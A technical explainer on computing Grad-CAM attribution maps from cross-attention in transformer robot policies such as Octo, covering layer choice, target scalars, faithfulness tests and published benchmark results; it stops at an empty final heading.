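# Grad-CAM on cross-attention in transformer robot policies: choosing a layer and testing what the map misses

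## Transformer policies, attention and Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) draws a heatmap over an image to mark the regions that contributed to a neural network's output. Researchers first applied it in 2016 to networks that classify photographs, and now also use it on models that steer robot arms from camera images. Such a model is called a policy because it maps observations to actions. A policy that takes a written instruction along with its camera images is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Current VLAs use the transformer, a network design very different from the one Grad-CAM was designed for.

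Such a heatmap can help an engineer find out why a policy fails. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) tested a policy named Octo in a toy kitchen, where a robot arm was instructed to put a carrot on a yellow plate. The arm succeeded about two times in three. It failed far more often when the scene also contained distractors, which are objects irrelevant to the task. These included a towel and a donut, and none of them changed the path the arm had to take. To repair the failure, an engineer needs to know which regions of the image the actions depend on, which may include the towel but not the donut.

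One way to find out is a perturbation test, which alters the towel's pixels, runs the policy again and compares the actions. This takes at least one extra run for every region. The alternative is an attribution map, which assigns importance scores to regions of the input using the network's internal numbers. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that this typically takes a tenth of the computation of methods that perturb the image. The map is useful to the engineer only if it agrees with the perturbation test.

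### From pixels and words to actions

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained the Octo policy on 800,000 robot episodes. Octo cuts the 256-by-256-pixel image from its main camera into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which become 256 tokens on a 16-by-16 grid. A pretrained language model turns the instruction into 16 more tokens. Octo adds a learned position vector to each token, and the sequence passes through 12 layers.

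Each layer does two jobs. Its attention step moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms every token separately. For the attention step the layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula that transformers still use:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

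The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for each pair of query and key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$, because large scores would push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1.

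In an invented example, the token for the word "carrot" attends to just three image patches, with scaled scores of 2 for the carrot patch, 1 for the towel patch and 0 for the plate patch. The softmax converts these scores to weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's output is 0.67 times the carrot patch's value vector, plus 0.24 times the towel's, plus 0.09 times the plate's.

A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The larger version of Octo has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so one pass through the network produces 144 matrices of attention weights. "The attention map" of such a policy is therefore made by selecting some of these matrices or averaging over them.

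The attention step adds to a token's vector rather than overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, which stays there unless a later layer removes it. By the middle of the network, information about the towel may have spread to tokens far from the towel's patches, and the vectors at the towel's patches may hold information about the carrot.

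An attention weight measures how strongly one token reads from another, but not what information is read, which depends on the value vector, or how later layers use it. For these reasons, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, object to the common practice of presenting raw attention as an explanation. Gradients may help, because they measure how the output responds when an attention weight changes.

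The network's final stage produces the actions. Octo adds learned readout tokens to the sequence, which collect information from the other tokens. A small diffusion network uses that information to refine random noise into a short sequence of future actions over 20 steps. In the kitchen trials, each action consisted of seven numbers: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one for whether it was open or closed. OpenVLA, the other policy in those trials, is a language model with 7 billion parameters, compared with Octo's 93 million. It generates its actions as tokens, as a chatbot generates words.

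Octo and OpenVLA date from 2024. Newer policies in use in 2026 include π0.5, which *MambaAct* (2026) takes as its base, and GR00T N1, SmolVLA and InternVLA-M1, which the overview *Physical AI* (2026) cites as examples of current design. Most generalist VLAs now join a large vision-language model, the backbone, to a smaller network called an action expert. The expert usually learns by flow matching, a relative of diffusion that also turns noise into actions step by step. *DiMaS* (2026) treats this pairing as the general design of state-of-the-art policies. Octo has no such backbone, so findings about its attention maps need to be tested again before they can be applied to these policies.

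### Two forms of cross-attention

In cross-attention between an instruction and an image, tokens from one attend to tokens from the other. The term covers two arrangements.

Some networks process text and images in separate streams and join them through cross-attention modules, where the queries come from one stream and the keys and values come from the other. The original transformer, a translation system, used this arrangement to draw on the source sentence when producing the output sentence. LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, uses it between text and image.

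Other networks, such as VisualBERT, place all tokens in one sequence and run ordinary self-attention over it. Octo does the same. There is no cross-attention module to inspect in these models, only a region of a larger matrix. Chefer and colleagues write the interactions as four blocks, with t for text and i for image. For Octo, counting the instruction and a single frame from the main camera, the blocks have these sizes:

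| | Keys from text | Keys from image |
|---|---|---|
| **Queries from text** | $A^{tt}$: 16 × 16 | $A^{ti}$: 16 × 256 |
| **Queries from image** | $A^{it}$: 256 × 16 | $A^{ii}$: 256 × 256 |

"Cross-attention" then means $A^{ti}$, in which words attend to patches, or $A^{it}$, in which patches attend to words. An attention mask can block either direction, which matters for Octo.

The arrangement also affects the attention weights. When words query an image through a separate module, the softmax runs over image tokens alone, so each word's weights over the image sum to 1. In a joint sequence, the softmax also covers the text tokens, so a word with weights totalling 0.9 on other words has 0.1 left for the entire image. Heatmaps are normally rescaled before display, so this word's map can look as vivid as the map of a word that puts almost all its weight on the image.

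The newest policies often have a separate cross-attention module through which the action expert reads the backbone's token features. GR00T N1, SmolVLA and InternVLA-M1 work this way, so the queries in that module come from action tokens. The expert in *VLAFlow* (2026) has no such module and reuses the keys and values that the backbone computed at each depth. A map from the expert's side relates actions to the scene, while a map from inside the backbone relates words to the scene, so the two may differ.

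### Grad-CAM for convolutional networks

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a channel, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. In the last convolutional layer of VGG, a standard classifier of the time, each grid is 14 by 14.

The method starts from one number, the score $y^c$ that the network gives to a class $c$ such as "dog", taken before the final softmax. Backpropagation yields the gradient of that score with respect to every activation $A^k_{ij}$, where $k$ is the channel and $i,j$ the position on the grid. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ positions and so obtains one weight per channel:

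$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the channels, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The heatmap is the grid $L^c$ enlarged to the size of the photograph. A channel with a large positive weight raises the score when it is active, and the map is bright where such channels are active. The ReLU discards places that lower the score, on the reasoning that these probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expected it to combine recognisable object parts with a usable grid; the fully connected layers after it lose the grid. They also noted that $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, not only a class score, so the method can be applied to robots. Whichever output is chosen is called the target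 scalar.

Grad-CAM's weakness is that it averages each channel's gradients over the image, which gives the channel the same weight everywhere, even where its effect on the score differs. If a channel is active in two places, with a gradient of +1 in one and −1 in the other, the average is 0 and the channel contributes nothing to the map, although changing it in either place would change the score. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that the map can also highlight places the network did not use. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient, with no averaging. The two methods agree at the last convolutional layer of networks that end by averaging each channel over the grid and then applying one fully connected layer, because the gradient there is the same at every position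 of a channel.

Grad-CAM assumes that each channel represents a visual pattern and that each grid position represents a place in the image. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that transformers satisfy neither assumption. Elhage and colleagues' account of the residual stream supports the point about channels. Leaving layer normalisation aside, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read and write it, and get the same behaviour, so a single component of a token's vector need not mean anything by itself. The patch tokens do have a known order, so a program can fold 256 of them back into a 16-by-16 grid, but this does not undo the mixing of information between tokens, which increases with depth.

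Many users of the method overlook this. Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers for vision, and 101 of them cited only the original paper or other methods designed for convolutional networks. Their sample comes from a few open-access venues and one search query, so the share in the wider literature may differ.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

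*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An attribution map is plausible to the extent that it matches the regions where a person would expect the model to look, and faithful to the extent that it matches what the output depends on.

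Draelos and Carin give an example in which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce different maps. A network labels a photograph "potted plant". The Grad-CAM map covers the plant, while the HiResCAM map also covers other parts of the picture. For networks ending in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM provably marks the locations that raised the score. The Grad-CAM map is more reassuring, but it leaves out part of what the network used.

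An odd-looking map can reveal a real but unwanted dependence in the model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses and found that its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctor images showed men and 93% of the nurse images showed women. After the team added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

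The same paper measured each quality. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with occlusion, a perturbation test that masks patches of the image and records the change in score, over 2,510 images. Guided backpropagation, a rival method, reached 0.168. Grad-CAM's correlation with records of where people looked when answering questions about pictures was 0.136, with a different model and task. Selvaraju and colleagues present the first figure as evidence of faithfulness, and Grad-CAM did beat the established methods they compared. But 0.254 is low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and they measured it on the kind of network Grad-CAM was designed for.

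Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since a person who could tell by eye which regions the model used would not need the map. They treat a heatmap as a claim that an experimenter can check by erasure. Erasing the regions it ranks highest should change the output, and erasing those it ranks lowest should not. This check assumes that regions contribute independently, but a towel and a donut might disturb a policy only in combination. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to pass everywhere, so they ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs. In the carrot scene, the low-ranked regions deserve the closest attention. If the map leaves the towel dark but blurring the towel shifts the motion that the policy commands, the map has missed an influence the engineer needs to know about.

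## How a Grad-CAM map is computed from cross-attention

To compute a Grad-CAM map from cross-attention, a program multiplies the attention weights from words to image patches by gradients, then averages the products to get one number per patch. Researchers who explain how they compute the map most often cite *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced ALBEF, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. Selvaraju had earlier led the work on Grad-CAM.

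### The procedure in ALBEF

ALBEF encodes the image with 12 transformer layers and the text with 6. A 6-layer multimodal encoder then combines the two, using cross-attention in each layer to add information from the encoded image to the text tokens. The text begins with an extra classification token, which collects information from the other tokens. ALBEF computes the matching score from this token's final vector.

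Li and colleagues used the maps to find the object that a phrase such as "green shirt" describes. The general procedure, with their choices filled in, runs as follows:

1. Run the model forward on the image and the phrase, and store the attention weights. ALBEF's input of 384 by 384 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 576 patch tokens.
2. Choose a layer. Li and colleagues took the third of the six cross-attention layers, where their maps located objects most accurately.
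3. Extract the text-by-image weights. Each head $h$ of the chosen layer has a matrix $A^h$ with one row per text token $i$ and one column per image token $j$. The image has a classification token too, and its column goes, because it has no place in the picture. If a model keeps all its tokens in one sequence, this step cuts a block out of a larger matrix.
4. Choose a target scalar $y$, here the matching score, and backpropagate from it to the chosen layer. This gives a gradient $G^h_{ij}=\partial y/\partial A^h_{ij}$ for every weight.
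5. Multiply each weight by its own gradient.
6. Average the products over all heads and all text tokens.
7. Fold the 576 results, row by row, into a grid of 24 by 24.
8. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by interpolating between neighbouring cells, and rescale it so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1.
9. If the application needs a region and not a shaded picture, keep only the values above a threshold.

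With $H$ heads and $M$ text tokens, the score of patch $j$ before rescaling is

$$r_j=\frac{1}{HM}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}G^h_{ij}A^h_{ij}$$

Li and colleagues did not need a threshold because they used the heatmap to rank candidate boxes from a separate object detector. They tested this on RefCOCO+, which has 141,564 phrases, each describing an object in a photograph. The highest-ranked box was correct for 58.5% of the phrases in the validation set. The best earlier method that also trained without annotated boxes reached 34.3%, though with weaker text embeddings. When Li and colleagues instead computed the map from the last layer of the image encoder, with the similarity between the separately encoded image and text as the target scalar, accuracy fell to 51.6%.

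Another test used a version of ALBEF that answers questions about pictures. It compared the maps with records of which parts of a blurred picture people chose to sharpen before answering, and the rank correlation was 0.205. Because people supplied the standard of comparison in both tests, the tests measure plausibility, not whether ALBEF's own score depends on the highlighted regions.

The description in *Align before Fuse* leaves the treatment of negative products open. *Plug-and-Play VQA* (2022), which describes a system for answering questions about pictures, is explicit on this point and sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying:

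$$r_j=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\max\left(0,G^h_{ij}\right)A^h_{ij}$$

The system samples patches with probability proportional to this score and generates captions from them, so that the captions cover what the question is about. These captions led to more correct answers than captions from all patches or from randomly chosen patches. The map therefore carries useful information about the question, but this comparison also does not test what the matching score depends on.

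### What weight times gradient measures

The product of weight and gradient has a definite meaning, which follows from the way a head computes its output. For word $i$, the output of one head is the weighted sum of value vectors:

$$o_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$$

Suppose one weight $A_{ij}$ changes while the other weights and the values stay fixed. The output $o_i$ then moves in the direction of $v_j$, and the weight can influence $y$ only through $o_i$. By the chain rule,

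$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j
\qquad\text{and so}\qquad
A_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}\cdot\left(A_{ij}v_j\right)$$

The vector $A_{ij}v_j$ is what patch $j$ adds to the head's output for word $i$. The product of $A_{ij}$ and its gradient, $\partial y/\partial A_{ij}$, estimates how much $y$ would fall if this addition vanished and everything else stayed the same. This first-order estimate treats the rest of the network as linear around its current state, so it can be far off if removing the addition would change how later layers respond to their inputs.

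The invented example from the previous section, in which the word "carrot" attends to three patches, shows how the gradient reorders them. Suppose that the value vectors have two entries and that $\partial y/\partial o_i$ is (1, 2):

| Patch | Weight | Value vector | Gradient | Weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 0.67 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Towel | 0.24 | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.72 |
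| Plate | 0.09 | (1, −1) | −1 | −0.09 |

The towel gets little more than a third of the attention the carrot gets, but its score is about twice as high because its value vector points in a direction that $y$ is sensitive to. A map of raw attention would have ranked the carrot first.

This calculation lets each weight change alone, which the softmax does not allow: a word that attends more to one patch attends less to the others. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that goes into the softmax, the derivative is

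$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_{ij}}=A_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}}-\sum_k A_{ik}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ik}}\right)$$

In the example, the sum over $k$ is 0.97 and the derivative for the carrot patch is −0.31. The map would mark the carrot as raising $y$, yet shifting attention towards the carrot would lower $y$, because most of the benefit came from the towel. Both numbers are correct, since the map's value describes the effect of deleting what the patch adds, while the derivative describes the effect of redirecting the word's attention.

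A related effect can make the map resemble raw attention. If all the value vectors share a common component, every gradient in the row contains the same constant, so multiplying the gradients by the attention weights adds a scaled copy of those weights to the map. This copy doesn't show which patches matter, because the weights always sum to 1 and the common component therefore adds the same amount to $y$ however the word's attention is distributed across the patches.

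The product also covers only what passes through one layer. The gradient accounts for everything later layers do with the head's output, but a patch may also affect $y$ through other paths. ALBEF's multimodal encoder applies cross-attention to the image in each of its six layers, so a map from the third layer omits whatever the same patch contributes through the other five.

### Where the image layout survives

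Grad-CAM for convolutional networks can use any layer that still has a spatial grid, but a cross-attention module offers fewer choices. Wall and colleagues examined each tensor in such a module for the common case in which text supplies the queries and the image supplies the keys and values. Only the image tokens entering the module and the attention matrix have an axis that runs over image patches. Multiplying the attention weights by the values produces one row per word, so an eight-word instruction gives eight rows, which cannot be rearranged into a map of the image. The later steps of the layer keep this shape.

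A map computed from the image-side input follows the original Grad-CAM formula, with the entries of each token's vector in place of channels. It marks patches whose features raise the target scalar. The words affect this map only through the gradient, whereas they also affect a map computed from the attention matrix through the attention weights.

In a transformer with a single sequence, the patches keep their own rows throughout, so there are more places to compute the map. Wall and colleagues list six per layer: the normalised input, the attention matrix, the output of each head, the normalised input to the feed-forward network, that network's output, and the sum that leaves the layer. All six have the right shape, but after the attention step each row also contains information from other patches. The popular library pytorch-grad-cam uses the first, the normalised input, so its map reflects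 the tokens before that layer's attention moves information between them.

### Averages, signs and words

Even with the attention matrix settled as the source, the order of operations changes the result. Suppose that one patch gets attention of 0.8 from one word and 0.2 from another, and that the gradients are +1 and −1:

| Order of operations | Calculation | Patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights and gradients separately, then multiply | 0.5 × 0 | 0 |
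| Multiply, then average | (0.8 − 0.2) / 2 | 0.3 |
| Multiply, set negative products to zero, then average | (0.8 + 0) / 2 | 0.4 |
| Multiply by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, then average | (0.8 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.5 |

With separate averages, the patch disappears from the map, although $y$ responds to both words' attention to it. Multiplying first gives 0.3, the patch's first-order contribution through the two words, divided by two. The other two versions can't be interpreted this way, because one counts only what raises $y$ and the other adds up the size of the influence in either direction.

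A variant closer to the original Grad-CAM treats heads as channels. It averages the gradients of each head into one weight and then adds up the attention matrices:

$$w_h=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}G^h_{ij}\qquad\qquad L_{ij}=\sum_h w_hA^h_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patches. Wall and colleagues give a version that averages over patches only, so each word has its own head weights, and then applies a ReLU. Pooling the gradients has the same weakness as Grad-CAM in convolutional networks, because gradients of opposite sign within a head can cancel. Multiplying entry by entry, as HiResCAM does, avoids this. Many papers call both procedures Grad-CAM.

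The map also depends on whether the ReLU is applied before or after the average over words and heads. If the two weights in the example are swapped, the average product is −0.3, and a ReLU after the average sets the patch to 0. A ReLU before the average gives 0.1 instead. Because attention weights are never negative, discarding negative gradients before the multiplication gives the same result as discarding negative products after it.

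Negative values can be worth keeping. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) compared positive, signed and absolute gradients on LXMERT, the question-answering model with separate cross-attention modules. Cui and colleagues asked the model whether a picture contained a zebra, and used the output for "yes" minus the output for "no" as the target scalar. In the signed map, the zebra counted towards "yes" and an elephant in the same picture counted towards "no". When the target was the output for a single answer, the signed maps were hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because a network can lower one output in many ways, while a difference specifies the alternative answer. They show only four examples, but the choice of target scalar clearly changed the maps.

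Averaging over words is also a problem because it gives "the" as much weight as "carrot". IteRPrimE, a later method described by Wall and colleagues for finding the object a phrase refers to, starts from this plain average and then gives more weight to the main words. Li and colleagues also drew separate maps for individual words and found that ALBEF could locate attributes and relationships as well as objects.

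Maps for single words fail towards the end of the network. ALBEF computes its matching score from the classification token alone, and the other text tokens cannot pass information to that token after the last cross-attention module. Their gradients there are therefore zero, and their maps are blank. Wall and colleagues describe a workaround that takes the head weights from the classification token's gradients and the attention from the chosen word. The resulting map is not blank, but it doesn't show a contribution to $y$, because it multiplies the chosen word's attention by the sensitivity of $y$ to the classification token's attention. The derivation above does not cover such a product.

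### Maps that combine layers

Two methods try to escape the restriction to a single layer. Chefer and colleagues keep the product of weight and gradient and follow it through the network. In each layer they set negative products to zero and average over heads, which gives one matrix $\bar{A}$. They then update a relevance matrix $R$, which starts as the identity because every token at first contains only itself:

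$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h\left(G^h\odot A^h\right)^+\qquad\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar{A}R$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. After two layers, $R$ is $I+\bar{A}_1+\bar{A}_2+\bar{A}_2\bar{A}_1$. The last term accounts for indirect attention, where a token in the second layer attends to another token that attended to the towel in the first. A map from the second layer alone would highlight the other token's position. The row of the final $R$ for the classification token becomes the heatmap.

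This rule is enough for a model with a single sequence. For separate cross-attention modules, Chefer and colleagues keep one relevance matrix for each pairing of text and image, and multiply the module's $\bar{A}$ by the relevance already accumulated among the words and among the patches. They also rescale the accumulated matrices, because multiplying by gradients makes the entries small compared with the identity. The method is still an approximation, since it skips the feed-forward networks and averages over heads before chaining the layers together.

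Chefer and colleagues tested the maps by removing image regions in order of their score and recording accuracy. When the highest-scoring regions are removed first, a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. On ViT-Base, a standard image classifier, their method scored 17.3, raw attention 24.0 and Grad-CAM 34.1. On LXMERT, accuracy held up well even after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with the lowest-scoring.

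Grad-CAM's poor result came from one variant, which pools head weights in the last attention layer. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on a classifier of the same type, but applied Grad-CAM to token vectors in the layer that worked best. This version scored 26.9, where lower is better, against 33.5 for pooled head weights and 17.3, again, for the method of Chefer and colleagues. At least for this classifier, following relevance through the layers therefore works better than even the stronger Grad-CAM variant.

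No variant of Grad-CAM was best in every test. On a small vision-language model, with the correct class as the target, using token vectors scored 22.9 and using pooled head weights scored 34.1, where lower is better. On a much larger model of the same family the order reversed, with 56.3 for token vectors and 39.3 for pooled head weights. Bousselham and colleagues used layer 8 for the token vectors in the small model and the last layer for the pooled weights, so the difference could come from the layer as well as the formula.

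Their own method, LeGrad, discards the attention weights and keeps the gradients. For each layer $l$ it computes a score $s^l$ by applying the model's final classifier to the average of that layer's tokens. It takes the gradient of $s^l$ with respect to the layer's attention weights, sets negative values to zero and averages over heads and query tokens. It then averages the resulting maps over all $L$ layers. With $n$ for the number of query tokens,

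$$E_j=\frac{1}{L}\sum_l\frac{1}{Hn}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^{l,h}_{ij}}\right)^+$$

As derived above, each gradient is $(\partial s^l/\partial o_i)\cdot v_j$, which does not include the patch's attention weight. LeGrad can therefore give a high score to a patch that the model almost ignored, if attending to it would have raised $s^l$. It measures sensitivity, whereas the product of weight and gradient measures contribution. LeGrad also differs from Grad-CAM by using the intermediate scores $s^l$, which the model does not compute in normal use.

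Bousselham and colleagues leave out the attention weights because raw attention often concentrates on a few background patches, which then show up as bright spots in maps that multiply by it. On the small vision-language model, LeGrad scored 14.0 in the removal test, where lower is better, against 17.7 for the method of Chefer and colleagues and 22.9 for Grad-CAM. Averaging Grad-CAM over layers in the same way barely improved its score, to 22.5. They attribute this to differences in the scale of activations between layers, which let some layers dominate the average.

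The same experiments show why plausibility should not be used to measure faithfulness. Bousselham and colleagues also measured how well the maps covered objects that people had marked in photographs. LeGrad scored 48.4, Grad-CAM 8.7 and the method of Chefer and colleagues 5.9. Grad-CAM did better than Chefer and colleagues' method at finding the marked objects but worse at finding the regions the classification depended on.

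Speed may also matter on a robot. Single-layer Grad-CAM processed 108 images a second and LeGrad processed 96, while Chefer and colleagues' method processed 21 because of its matrix products.

### Thresholds and corrections

The last steps can change which method appears best. Chefer and colleagues turned heatmaps for an object detector called DETR into masks and compared these with the outlines of objects in 5,000 photographs. They set the threshold with Otsu's method, which picks the cutoff that best separates the values into two groups. Cui and colleagues repeated the test with their own way of combining layers, which omits the rescaling and keeps information from the two sources separate.

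At Otsu's threshold, the method of Chefer and colleagues had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 11.6 for Cui and colleagues' version with positive gradients and 8.0 with absolute gradients. At 0.3 times that threshold, the order reversed, with scores of 7.1, 8.9 and 9.1 respectively. Cui and colleagues chose the lower threshold because its masks looked most like the heatmaps, after the results at Otsu's threshold had contradicted their visual impression. The second ranking is therefore weak support for their method, but the reversal shows that a mask's score can depend as much on the threshold as on the map.

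Cui and colleagues also added the rescaling back into their own method. The pictures then looked like those of Chefer and colleagues, and precision at Otsu's threshold rose from 11.6 to 13.2. Cui and colleagues regard the rescaling as a source of noise that happens to raise precision at the standard threshold. At the lower threshold, it reduced precision from 8.9 to 7.3.

Bousselham and colleagues found that SigLIP, another vision-language model, produced bright background regions regardless of the prompt or method. To correct for this, they computed a second map for the uninformative prompt "a photo of" and blanked the original map wherever the second exceeded 0.8. This correction is reasonable for locating a named object but unsuitable for finding distractors, because it could erase a towel that influences the policy under every instruction.

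### What published papers specify

For a transformer, saying "we used Grad-CAM" leaves most of these choices unspecified. Wall and colleagues counted the possibilities for ViT-B/16, a standard image classifier. With 12 layers, six places to extract features in each layer, and two ways of weighting them, there are 144 possible maps for one image and one class, before choosing a threshold. A cross-attention model adds the choice of which word to compute the map for.

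Their audit of 175 papers found that authors seldom narrow this down. Of these papers, 101 (58%) cited only methods for convolutional networks, 13 cited no work on Grad-CAM, and 17 cited only the pytorch-grad-cam library, which supplies code but no argument that the method suits transformers. In another 18, the authors cited a paper with a suitable adaptation but did not say that they had used it.

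The remaining 26 papers, about 15%, either justified their adaptation or traced it to earlier work. Half of them described their own method, though some omitted details such as the layer or the treatment of the classification token. The other 13 adopted an existing method, eight of them ALBEF's.

Wall and colleagues point out that when authors have so many maps to choose from, they can pick the most convincing one, intentionally or not. In 135 of the papers the map was only an illustration. In 23 it was part of a working system, for example to choose which patches to mask or where to start outlining an object, so an unstated choice of map can change the system's output. To show how much the maps can differ, Wall and colleagues drew them for a single photograph of a terrier. Some were bright on the dog, some on its surroundings, and some were almost the reverse of others. One photograph is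 not enough to show how often this happens or which map is most faithful, and they do not recommend a particular variant.

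## Applying the method to a policy that outputs actions

Grad-CAM backpropagates from a single number, the target scalar. For an image classifier, the natural target is the score of the class in question, but a policy has no equally obvious one. Octo predicts four actions at a time with seven numbers each, so applying Grad-CAM requires picking one of these 28 numbers or combining them. This choice determines what a bright patch on the map means.

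### Choosing the target scalar

| Target scalar | What a high score for a patch means |
|---|---|
| Logit of one action bin | The patch raised the score of that bin |
| Logit of one bin minus the logit of another | The patch raised the first bin's score relative to the second's |
| One component of a continuous action | The patch pushed the action in the positive direction along that axis |
| Length of the commanded displacement | The patch made the movement longer |
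| One component of a single denoising step's output | The patch raised that number at that step, whatever happened later |
| Sum of the readout token's entries | The patch raised the total of an internal vector |

The first two options suit policies such as OpenVLA, which divide the range of each action component into bins and generate one token per component. Every bin has a logit, so bins can take the place of classes. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so a patch that raises every bin's logit by 2 gets a high score without making any bin more likely. Subtracting another bin's logit removes this effect. If the target is the logit for "2 mm left" minus the logit for "2 mm right", the map marks the patches that raised the first logit relative to the second.

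OpenVLA generates its tokens in order, and each one becomes an input for the next. Gradients can't pass through the choice of a token because that choice is discrete. If the towel changed the first token and the first token changed the second, a map for the second token omits the towel's influence through the first.

For a continuous action, the simplest target is one component, such as the gripper's sideways displacement. Which direction counts as positive is a convention of the robot's coordinate system. A ReLU would remove every patch with a negative contribution to the displacement, so reversing the axis would change which patches appear on the map. Keeping the signs of the contributions, or taking their absolute values, avoids this.

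The length of the displacement doesn't depend on the axes, but it has a blind spot. If $p$ is the displacement, then for any attention weight $A$

$$\frac{\partial \lVert p\rVert}{\partial A}=\frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial A}$$

Applying Grad-CAM to the length of the commanded displacement captures only changes along the direction of movement. Suppose the policy commands a displacement of (3, 4) mm in the plane of the table, and the towel contributes (0.8, −0.6) mm of it. This contribution is 1 mm long and at right angles to the movement, so the towel scores 0 although it shifts the gripper sideways. A length computed over all seven numbers in the action would also mix distances, angles and the gripper's state, so the map would depend on the units.

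One remedy is to compute a separate score $r_j^{(d)}$ for patch $j$ with each component $d$ as the target, and then combine the scores:

$$r_j=\sqrt{\sum_d\left(r_j^{(d)}\right)^2}$$

The towel's score is now 1 mm. This calculation takes one backward pass per component, or 12 for the three displacements in each of Octo's four actions. It is close to what Hancock and colleagues measured in their perturbation test, which compared displacements but not rotation or the gripper.

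### Targets inside a diffusion or flow head

Octo's action head makes the choice harder because it produces the actions in 20 steps. The head is a three-layer network. As Ghosh and colleagues describe it, the process starts from random noise $x^K$, with $K=20$, and repeats the update

$$x^{k-1}=\alpha\left(x^k-\gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(x^k,e,k)+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)\right)$$

Here $e$ is the readout token's final vector, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise to remove, and $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$ is a small amount of fresh noise. The constants $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ come from a fixed schedule.

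The transformer runs only once per prediction, and the head reuses $e$ in all 20 steps. The image and the instruction can therefore affect the target scalar $y$ only through $e$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\frac{\partial y}{\partial e}\cdot\frac{\partial e}{\partial A}$$

In Octo-Base, the larger version, $e$ has 768 entries, so choosing a target scalar amounts to choosing a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Two targets produce the same map after rescaling if their gradients with respect to $e$ point in the same direction, but can produce very different maps otherwise.

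To explain an action the robot would carry out, one can fix all the random noise, run the 20 denoising steps and backpropagate from one component of the resulting action. A different draw of noise gives a different action and a different map. Averaging over draws does not always solve this. Ghosh and colleagues chose a diffusion head partly so that Octo could represent several distinct ways of acting in the same situation. If half the sampled actions pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the cup's gradients for sideways movement may cancel in the average.

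Backpropagating from a single denoising step takes less compute. But the map then explains only one estimate of the noise, and the remaining steps may reduce or reverse that estimate's effect on the action.

A flow-matching head involves the same choice between the final action and the output of one step. In newer policies whose action expert cross-attends to the backbone, the expert runs at every step with different attention weights, so the map also depends on which step the weights come from.

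Some policies have two kinds of output. The documentation of OpenTau, a software project that implements several VLAs, describes a version of π0.5 with both a flow-matching head and a head for discrete action tokens. Maps computed from the two heads can differ for the same image and instruction. The discrete tokens come from FAST, which compresses a whole sequence of actions, so the logit of one token doesn't correspond to one movement along one axis.

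### What Octo's mask allows

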